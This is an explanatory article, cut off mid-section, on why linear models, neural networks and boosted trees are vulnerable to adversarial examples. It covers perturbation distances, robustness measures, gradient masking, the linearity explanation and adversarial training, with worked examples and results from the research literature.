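# Why linear models, neural networks and boosted trees are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and which are most susceptible

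## What is an adversarial example, and how is a model's susceptibility measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed in a small way so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the textbook case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. A spammer who swaps a few words to get past a filter does much the same thing. Researchers call the change a perturbation and a procedure for finding one an attack.

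Research on adversarial examples predates the current generation of neural networks. A taxonomy of machine learning attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups showed adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters. Neural networks for image recognition became the main target only from 2013. Most later research is about these networks, so the weakness can easily be mistaken for one that only they have.

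### The evasion problem and the four distances

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and a distance $d$, find the $x'$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

In words: find the nearest input that receives a different answer. The formula applies to any classifier, which is why it can serve for comparing very different kinds of model. It also contains no mention of the true label. Researchers supply that part themselves, by starting from inputs that the model classifies correctly and assuming that a small enough change leaves the truth alone. (With a large enough change a handwritten 2 really does become a 6, and a model that changes its answer is then right to do so.)

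Which adversarial example is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and four distances are in common use. For example, suppose a model receives the four-feature input $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4)$, and the perturbations $A = (0.3, 0, -0.4, 0)$ and $B = (0.2, 0.2, -0.2, 0.2)$ both fool it.

| Distance | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
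| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Perturbation A is smaller in L0 and L1, and B is smaller in L2 and L-infinity. Which change is smallest therefore depends on the distance used, and a model that is robust under one distance may do badly under another.

Each distance favours a different kind of change. L0 counts the features an attacker changes, regardless of how far each one moves. This roughly fits stickers on a road sign, which completely cover a small part of the image. L1 also favours changing few features, but it takes the size of each change into account. L2 favours smaller changes spread over more features. L-infinity suits faint noise over a whole picture because it measures only the largest change to any feature, so an attacker who moves one feature by some amount can move all the others by the same amount without increasing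 the distance.

Perturbation sizes measured with different distances can't be compared directly. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) points out that an L1 perturbation of 5, spread evenly over an image from MNIST, changes each pixel by only about 0.006. (MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, and each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1.) An L-infinity perturbation of 0.1 can change every pixel by as much as 0.1. With yes-or-no features, some distances are no longer useful. Every change has size 1, so L1 counts changes, as L0 does, and the L-infinity distance to any altered input is 1.

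### Two measures of susceptibility

One way to measure a model's susceptibility is to solve the evasion problem for many inputs and report the size of the minimal perturbation, usually as a median. The other is to fix a perturbation budget, epsilon, and report the robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the model already misclassifies or that some perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify.

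These are two views of the same data. Write $r(x)$ for the minimal perturbation of a test input $x$, with $r(x) = 0$ where the model is wrong from the start. Then

$$\text{robust test error at } \epsilon \;=\; \text{share of test inputs with } r(x) \le \epsilon .$$

At a budget of zero, this is the ordinary test error, and it can only rise as the budget grows. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack software, plots robust accuracy, which is one minus this error, against the budget and uses the whole curve instead of a single point.

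The curve is useful because the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Suppose two models are tested on five inputs. The first model's minimal perturbations are 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, and the second's are 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.05, the first model has a robust test error of 40% and the second has an error of zero. At a budget of 0.10, the first model's error is still 40%, but the second's is 100%. The first model also has the larger median perturbation, 0.20 against 0.08. Anyone who calls one model "more robust" based on a single budget should therefore tell the reader that they chose that budget.

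### When the attack is too weak

Both measures require the true minimum. An exact attack finds it, but *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and exact attacks take too much computation for large networks with standard training. Researchers therefore mostly use best-effort attacks. These usually follow the gradient, which lists how fast the model's loss (its training penalty for wrong answers) changes as each feature changes. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every feature by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one.

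A best-effort attack can miss adversarial examples, so it can overestimate the minimal perturbation and underestimate the robust test error, but not the reverse. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.06, the true minimum is 0.06 or less. If it finds none within the budget, one may still exist. Much of the literature reports "robust accuracy", which originally meant accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed step, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A certified bound gives a lower limit, because it proves how much damage any attack within the budget can do at most.

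In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the gap between the distance an attack finds and the true minimum. They used a network small enough for exact methods, with fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They tried to make it misclassify ten images as each of the nine wrong digits, first with a strong best-effort attack and then with a verification program that narrows the distance down until it can prove that no closer adversarial example exists. In L-infinity distance, the program finished on 38 of the 90 attempts. On those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038, with a mean improvement per case of about 12%. The attack was therefore fairly close on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because following the gradient can get stuck in a local minimum.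 Random starting steps did not help much.

The gap also varies between inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which also used an exact method on MNIST networks, found that PGD from a single random start succeeds very often when the minimal perturbation is small and less often as it grows. PGD can therefore exaggerate real differences between models, because it misses more adversarial examples when the model is harder to fool.

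A model's measured susceptibility also depends on how the attack is implemented. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image networks, allowed each the same number of queries to the model, and scored each by how close its perturbations came to the best that any of them had found. One well-regarded attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in L1 distance with its original code and about 26% in another library. The second version restarted five times, while the original started only once, and it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. The one-step gradient attack's score also varied with the distance measure, from 28% in L1 to about 63% in L-infinity.

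If one model family faces an exact attack and another a best-effort attack, the second can look more robust than it is, by an unknown amount. Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison has this imbalance because they used exact attacks on tree ensembles and linear models, but best-effort attacks on their neural network and kernel machine.

### Gradient masking

A worse failure, called gradient masking, occurs when the gradient carries no useful information and the attack barely changes the input. The model appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed a way around this. The attacker trains a smooth substitute for the target model, builds adversarial examples against the substitute, and feeds them to the target. Up to 71.25% of these examples fooled one model that had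 been hardened only against small perturbations.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the attacks targets defences that clean up each image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it. Because the filter's output looks much like its input, the attacker runs the filter as normal but computes the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged.

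They also list ways to check whether an attack is working properly. Many-step attacks should succeed more often than one-step attacks, and attacks that use the model's internals should succeed more often than attacks that do not. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker can then replace the input entirely. If any of these checks fails, the problem is probably in the attack.

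Gradient masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports it in undefended networks trained on voting data. The models were often so confident that limited-precision arithmetic rounded their output probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient came out as zero. Changing the attack's loss function fixed this. Masking and its deliberate variants were still the most common reason for wrong robustness claims in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defences.

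### How each kind of model reaches an answer

A linear model computes a score, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results and a constant. The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Logistic regression, the most familiar example, also converts the score into a probability. The gradient of the score is the vector of weights, so it is the same for every input.

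A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network stacks many such weighted sums in layers. After each hidden layer, it sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As long as a change to the input doesn't alter which values are set to zero, the whole network acts as a single weighted sum of the inputs, so it is locally linear.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether pixel 300 is above 0.4. The last test leads to a leaf, which holds a fixed output. The output stays constant as a feature moves between thresholds and jumps only when the feature crosses one. Because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, a naive gradient attack would make the tree look perfectly robust even if it were not, an effect called gradient masking.

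A random forest trains many decision trees independently, each on a random resample of the training data and with a random choice of features at each split. It then combines their outputs by voting or averaging.

Boosting builds trees in sequence, training each new tree to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. To classify an input, the model adds one leaf value from each tree and uses the sign of the total. The trees are usually shallow, but there may be a thousand of them.

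A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. With the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, the similarity to a training example $x_i$ is $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$, which approaches zero as the input moves away from $x_i$. The kernel machine in most comparisons is a support vector machine (SVM) with this kernel.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does little in training beyond storing the training set. To classify a new input, it finds the $k$ closest stored examples, where $k$ is fixed and can be 1, and returns their majority label.

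### Is the weakness peculiar to neural networks?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so many tiny changes to an input with many features add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The paper remarked that people often see the flaw as specific to deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". It also suggested that more non-linear model families, such as RBF networks, are more resistant.

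Goodfellow and colleagues held that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. Two years later, Kantchelian and colleagues reported that boosted trees, "despite their extreme non-linearity", were easier to fool than a neural network. Both claims can be true, because adversarial examples may have other causes too. But the tree result undermines the inference that a model far from linear must be safe.

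That inference matters because, if only neural networks had the weakness, switching to another model family would fix it. In a LessWrong comment thread under *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, a post published by May 2018, one commenter proposed listing the paradigms that might overtake deep learning, scoring them on resistance to adversarial examples and other criteria, and promoting the winner. The commenter asked whether anyone had spent five minutes considering how vulnerable gcForest, a layered relative of the random forest, was likely to be. Someone replied that people had, and that "deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples".

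A 2015 blog post blamed linearity for adversarial examples, which made intuitive sense, and proposed an attack on random forests without testing it. The first commenter was not convinced and guessed that forests would be less susceptible than deep models. The commenter reasonably argued that if fooling a forest means altering the input until it really looks like another class, then the forest has no flaw. Another participant replied with a paper by Kantchelian and colleagues, in which the random forest does much worse than the neural network under small perturbations.

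There was already other evidence against the hope. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow lists as a common misconception the idea that deep learning is more vulnerable than other kinds of machine learning. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) tested neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours, and found that adversarial examples built against one kind of model often fool another. Still, the tree result that settled the exchange came from a single task, telling handwritten 2s from 6s. One participant also observed that decision trees do not work that well on the tasks where people usually study adversarial examples.

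## Why can a linear model be fooled by tiny changes?

Linear models are a good place to start because a formula gives their minimal perturbations. This mostly avoids the measurement problems that affect other model families, such as searches that stop too early and misleading gradients.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should not react to changes that small, but a linear model with enough features can react strongly to them.

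### How small changes add up

Write a linear model's score as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features, and add a perturbation $\eta$ to the input:

$$f(x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta + b = f(x) + w \cdot \eta .$$

The score moves by $w \cdot \eta$, whatever the input was. Now suppose the score is positive and an attacker wants to push it below zero, with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$. Each feature contributes its own term $w_i\eta_i$, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The best choice is to lower the feature by $\epsilon$ if its weight is positive and raise it by $\epsilon$ if its weight is negative. Either way, the term equals $-\epsilon|w_i|$. The worst perturbation is therefore $\eta = -\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and it gives

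$$f(x + \eta) = f(x) - \epsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = f(x) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

For an input with a negative score, the attacker reverses all the signs. If the $n$ weights have an average absolute value of $m$, their absolute values sum to $mn$, and the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many features there are, but its effect on the score grows with $n$.

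The minimal perturbation follows directly. The attacker needs a shift as large as the score itself, so

$$r_\infty(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}, \qquad r_2(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_2} .$$

The second formula is the ordinary distance from a point to a flat surface. The shortest route is perpendicular to the surface, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In L1 distance, the attacker can reach the surface with the smallest change by altering only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the distance is $|f(x)| / \max_i |w_i|$. All three formulas assume that features can take any value. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the true distance can be larger, since a black pixel can't get any darker.

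### A worked example

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one input has a score of 3. In logistic regression, that score corresponds to a predicted probability of about 95%.

The absolute weights sum to 100, so the smallest L-infinity perturbation that brings the score from 3 to zero is 3/100 = 0.03. Changing one feature by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing all 10,000 features by that amount can lower it by 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.03 is about eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Doubling the change to 0.06 takes the score to −3, and the model then gives the wrong class a probability of 95%.

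Suppose a coin toss instead decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.03. Each contribution is still 0.0003 in size, but about half raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here, so the score typically moves by 100 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundred times less than with the chosen signs. The score stays close to 3 and would have to move 100 standard deviations to reach zero.

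The gap between chosen and random signs widens as features are added. With the same weights and the same change of 0.03 per feature, the shifts in the score are:

| Features | Chosen signs | Random signs (typical) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

(The score of an unaltered input may also grow with the number of features, which is the main objection to blaming high dimension.)

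### Why random noise is a poor test

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that every linear classifier has this gap in L2 distance. For random noise to change the answer with any given small probability, it must be longer than the minimal perturbation by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{n}$. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the relation to nonlinear models.

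In L-infinity distance, the gap between noise and an attack depends on how widely the model spreads its weight as well as on the number of features. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the factor as roughly $\lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2$. In the worked example it is 100/1, and for a weight vector pointing in a random direction it is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. If a model puts all its weight on one feature, the factor is 1 and noise does about as much damage as an attack, however many other features the input has.

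The gap also appears on real data. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear SVM to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to a length of 1. The smallest perturbation that changed the model's answer had an average L2 length of 0.08. Random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 to change the answer in 1% of draws. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so random noise could be longer than that and still almost never change the answer.

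Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found a similar contrast in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that drew attention to adversarial examples in deep learning. They fooled a linear classifier on every MNIST image with an average change of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square). With random noise almost five times as large, its error was only 15.6%.

A model can therefore handle random noise well and still be very easy to fool. Training on noise is also a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Noise has zero average effect on a weighted sum, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so most noisy training inputs are hardly more difficult than clean ones. When they trained a neural network with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

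### The 2014 results on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on perturbed ones. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to all ten digits by giving each its own weighted sum, had an error rate of 99.9% on perturbed images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 79.3%.

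For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation derived above in one step, because the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the weight vector. With ten classes, the method only approximates the worst perturbation, which depends on which wrong digit the attacker aims for. A stronger attack could therefore raise the softmax model's error rate, but only slightly, since it is already 99.9%.

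The attack on logistic regression also needs very little computation. The worst perturbation depends on the weights and not on the input, so the attacker can use a single pattern for the whole dataset, adding it to every image of one digit and subtracting it from every image of the other.

But a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white, and more than eight times the change in the worked example. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should cope with changes of this size because MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits easily. That is a fair reason to count the results as failures of the model. But the changes are plainly visible, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, so the experiment doesn't show that imperceptible changes can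 fool a linear model on MNIST.

### Accidental steganography

Goodfellow and colleagues describe what happens in a linear model as "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a holiday photograph. A linear model responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the input are much stronger.

In the worked example, suppose we change each feature by 0.04 in the direction that lowers the score, then add random changes of 0.3 per feature. The random changes are more than seven times as large and are what a person would notice, but they typically move the score by only 0.3. The smaller changes lower it by 4, so the input still ends up in the wrong class.

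Training can also lead a model to rely on a faint pattern of this kind. Fawzi and colleagues constructed a set of small square images, each with one line across it. In one class the line is vertical and every pixel is slightly brighter, by an amount $a$. In the other class the line is horizontal and every pixel is darker by $a$. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line. A linear classifier can't do that here, but it can add up all the pixels and check whether the total is high or low, which gives perfect accuracy for any positive $a$. An attacker only has to shift every pixel by $a$ to reach the boundary, so if $a$ is 0.001, a model with no errors fails after a change of 0.001 per pixel.

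A slightly more flexible model is much more robust on the same task. For images of two by two pixels, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier that multiplies neighbouring pixels together to detect the direction of the line. The smallest perturbation that changes its prediction has an L2 length of about 0.71 regardless of $a$, and it visibly changes the line. Both classifiers have zero error on clean images, so test accuracy alone would not reveal the difference in robustness.

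### Rare pockets or a common direction?

Before the linear argument, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a competing explanation, that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so they almost never turn up in a test set, but are scattered densely, like the rational numbers, so one lies close to nearly every input. Later writers call the hypothetical regions containing these examples "pockets".

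Tanay and Griffin illustrate the comparison with an artificial classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A random real number is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier is almost certain to pass a random test. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. The example shows that near-perfect accuracy is logically compatible with adversarial examples everywhere. But Tanay and Griffin ask why a neural network would learn such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong non-linearity of deep networks but did not describe a mechanism.

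A linear model's boundary is flat and everything beyond it gets the other label, so the adversarial examples for a given input fill a large, connected region rather than isolated pockets. This means the attacker doesn't need to find a precise point. In the worked example, an attacker who changes 10% of the features in the wrong direction still achieves 80% of the full effect, and can make up the difference by changing each feature by 0.0375 instead of 0.03. If a quarter of the changes are in the wrong direction, 0.06 per feature is enough.

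The linear view also explains why natural test data rarely reveals the problem. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost never well aligned with the weights, so adversarial examples can fill half of the input space and still be rare among random perturbations. Linear models, which Szegedy and colleagues also fooled, can therefore be vulnerable without pockets of adversarial examples. Deep networks may still have such pockets, but Goodfellow and colleagues found wide, continuous stretches of wrong answers when they moved an image in the attack direction on one network.

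### Training a linear model to resist

Because the worst perturbation is known, it can go straight into the training objective. Write the correct label as $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, so that $y f(x)$ is positive when the model is right. Logistic regression normally minimises the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right).$$

This loss rises as $y f(x)$ falls, and the worst perturbation lowers $y f(x)$ by exactly $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. The loss on worst-case inputs is therefore

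$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(y f(x) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1)}\right).$$

The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed is correct only for $y = 1$. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, which also covers other distances. For an L2 budget, $\lVert w \rVert_2$ replaces $\lVert w \rVert_1$. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. Multi-step attacks such as PGD offer no advantage during training, since one step already finds the worst case.

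The new loss resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss to keep weights small. The difference is where the penalty goes. Weight decay adds it to the loss, while adversarial training subtracts it from the score before computing the loss. Take the weights from the worked example, with $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, so that the worst perturbation moves the score by 1. Weight decay with $\lambda = 0.01$ also costs 1. The cost per input then looks like this:

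| $y f(x)$ | Clean loss | Added by adversarial training | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong) | 3.05 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 3 (right) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 (right by a wide margin) | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 1 |

Adversarial training stops penalising the weights once the model classifies an input correctly by a wide margin, but weight decay keeps penalising them at the full rate. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call weight decay the more "worst case" of the two. On inputs that the model gets wrong, adversarial training penalises the weights almost as much as weight decay does, so it worsens the fit of a model that already fits the data poorly.

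Scaling up all the weights doesn't avoid the penalty. If every weight doubles, the score doubles, but so does the amount by which the attack can reduce it. The model withstands the attack exactly when $y f(x)$ exceeds $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, meaning that its prediction is correct and the minimal perturbation is larger than the budget.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the threat even more. It penalizes the weights as if an attacker could push every class's score in the worst direction at once, but usually no single perturbation aligns with all the weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this problem when training neural networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training data.

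Adversarial training makes linear models more robust. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, on seven regression datasets. When they perturbed the test inputs by up to 0.2, the adversarially trained model predicted better on all seven. The gain was small on diamond prices, where R², the share of variance explained, was 0.64 compared with 0.61 for the Lasso. It was larger on the abalone dataset, where the adversarially trained model had an R² of 0.18 and the Lasso had −0.37, which is worse than always guessing the average.

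### Why a linear model can't be flat around its data

A model could resist small changes by giving the same score everywhere near a training example and changing it only in the empty space between the classes. A linear model can't do this because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. Making the score flat around one input requires setting all the weights to zero, which gives every input the same score, so the model can no longer separate the classes.

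A classifier can be robust without being flat, as long as its boundary stays more than $\epsilon$ away from every example. But a linear model has only one flat boundary for all the examples, and this can fail. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), illustrates the problem with a box of size $\epsilon$ around each training point. A straight line can separate the points but cuts through some of the boxes, while a curved line can go around them.

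A linear model can be easy to fool even when the classes are far apart. Suppose one class has examples at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the other has a single example at (5, 0.2). Examples from different classes are 5 apart in L-infinity distance. But a linear model's score for the average of two inputs is the average of their scores, so if it labels (0, 0) and (10, 0) correctly, it must put (5, 0) in the same class. That point is only 0.2 away from the other class's example, and the boundary has to pass between them. No linear model that classifies all three examples correctly can therefore tolerate changes of more than 0.1 to every one of them. A nearest-neighbour classifier would tolerate changes of about 2.4.

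Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier makes no errors and the two classes are equally common, the average L2 distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages. No training method can make a linear model exceed this limit without giving up some accuracy. In the line images, the class averages differ by only $2a$ per pixel, so no accurate linear classifier could be more robust there. In photographs, objects appear in so many positions and shapes that the averages of two classes can be close together even when the individual images look nothing alike.

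A neural network doesn't face the same restriction. With one hidden layer and enough units, it can approximate a function that is flat around every training example and still separates the classes. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that standard training does nothing to favour such a function.

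## Are linearity and high dimension enough to cause adversarial examples?

Linearity and high dimension are not enough on their own to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin raised three objections to Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that they are. First, a model's score on an unperturbed input can grow with the number of features as fast as the change an attack makes to that score. Second, some linear classifiers with thousands of inputs have no adversarial examples. Third, the perturbations that fool linear models on handwritten digits look nothing like those that fool deep networks. The first objection matters most for the original argument, and it is correct for only some data.

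### Does the score keep up with the attack?

An attack can move a linear score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight, but the clean score is also a sum over the $n$ features. Tanay and Griffin argue that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as $n$ grows, the clean score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra features.

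They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST by enlarging the images from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gives 51 times as many features. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added slight random noise at both sizes. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The L2 perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the larger images have more pixels to spread it over. The typical change per pixel was 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so the extra dimensions made almost no difference.

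Interpolation is a special case, though, because each new pixel nearly copies its neighbours. The score's growth depends on whether the products $w_i x_i$ tend to have the same sign. If new features repeat the old signal, the products have the same sign as often as before and the score grows like $n$. If the weights are unrelated to the input, positive and negative products mostly cancel and the score is only about $ms\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the features' typical distance from their average. The attacker chooses the signs of the perturbation, so the shift is $\epsilon m n$ in both cases.

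| | Clean score | Shift from the attack | Smallest change per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features repeat the old signal | grows like $n$ | grows like $n$ | stays the same |
| Weights are unrelated to the input | grows like $\sqrt{n}$ | grows like $n$ | shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

With unrelated weights, the smallest change is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ is 0.3, this is 0.011 for 784 features and 0.0015 for 40,000. But the score of such a classifier would carry no information about the class. Theorems about networks with random weights cover this case. Training aligns the weights with the classes at least partly, so a working model lies between the two rows.

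Suppose each feature leans towards the correct class by a small amount $\mu$ and has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model that adds up all $n$ features with equal weights gets a signal of $n\mu$ and noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. It is right 99.9% of the time if the signal is three times the noise, which requires $\mu = 3\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, $\mu$ is 0.015. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.015 towards the wrong class brings a typical score to zero, and a shift of 0.03 makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time. With a million features, changes a tenth as large are enough to fool an equally accurate model.

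High dimension therefore makes a linear model fragile when the evidence for the class is spread over many independent features, each too weak to be useful alone. If every added feature is as informative as the earlier ones, the model becomes more accurate and no easier to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues are right that a linear model "can have adversarial examples if its input has sufficient dimensionality", but high dimension doesn't guarantee them.

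Photographs do contain thinly spread evidence. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) examined linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each feature was a weighted sum of pixels along one of the directions in which the images vary. The features that were easiest to disturb were also the least useful for classification, so no single feature was both fragile and useful. But Goh then added up all the fragile features, giving each the sign that agreed with the label, and the combined feature was both fragile and useful.

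### Does a higher resolution make real images easier to attack?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided the problem of artificial copies by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that each resolution showed the same content. The three tasks were to recognise vegetable seeds, to recognise dishes of food, and to tell which image generator had made a picture. Combining the four resolutions and three tasks with four network designs and four training or defence methods required 192 networks.

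For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel at which a gradient attack had fooled it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, this figure for the most robust network fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on the generator task. The typical change per pixel, which is the square root of this figure, therefore shrank by factors of about 2.4 and 4.8. It would have shrunk by a factor of 6.25 under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, and not at all if the signals were perfectly repeated. For an undefended ResNet-50 (a standard image network) on food, the typical change fell from 0.0037 to 0.0013, and both values are smaller than one step of an 8-bit image.

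This fits the idea that a sharper photograph adds new, weak evidence, while enlarging a digit only repeats existing evidence. The effect was also strongest on the generator task, which probably depends on faint traces in the image. But the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation. One of the four designs uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, and resizes every picture to 224×224. It has the same number of inputs at every resolution, yet without any defence its typical change on food still fell by a factor of about 2.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the data and its geometry or from how the networks are built.

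### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear model is not vulnerable to adversarial examples. The images are 100×100 pixels, and the left half of each is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class makes no errors on new images. It gives pixels in the left half weights near zero and weights all pixels in the right half equally.

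To reach this model's boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to grey, which takes a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels. A person would also say that the grey version lies between the two classes. Changing each of those pixels by another 0.5 turns the right half white, and the image then belongs to the other class. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension can't be enough to cause adversarial examples.

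Tanay and Griffin admit that the task is very artificial, but it exposes a gap in the linear explanation, which gives no way to predict which classes of images will be vulnerable. In this task, each pixel on the right can separate the classes alone, so a classifier doesn't need to combine weak evidence from many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection is that the perturbations that fool linear models look different from those that fool deep networks. On MNIST, the weights of a linear model roughly resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, so the attack draws a visible, blurred trace of one digit over the other. The perturbations that Goodfellow and colleagues used against GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, were invisible and looked like random noise. This difference would make the ease of fooling a linear model on digits weak evidence about why deep networks fail, but Tanay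 and Griffin's next experiments show that noisy, nearly invisible perturbations can fool a linear model too.

### Boundary tilting

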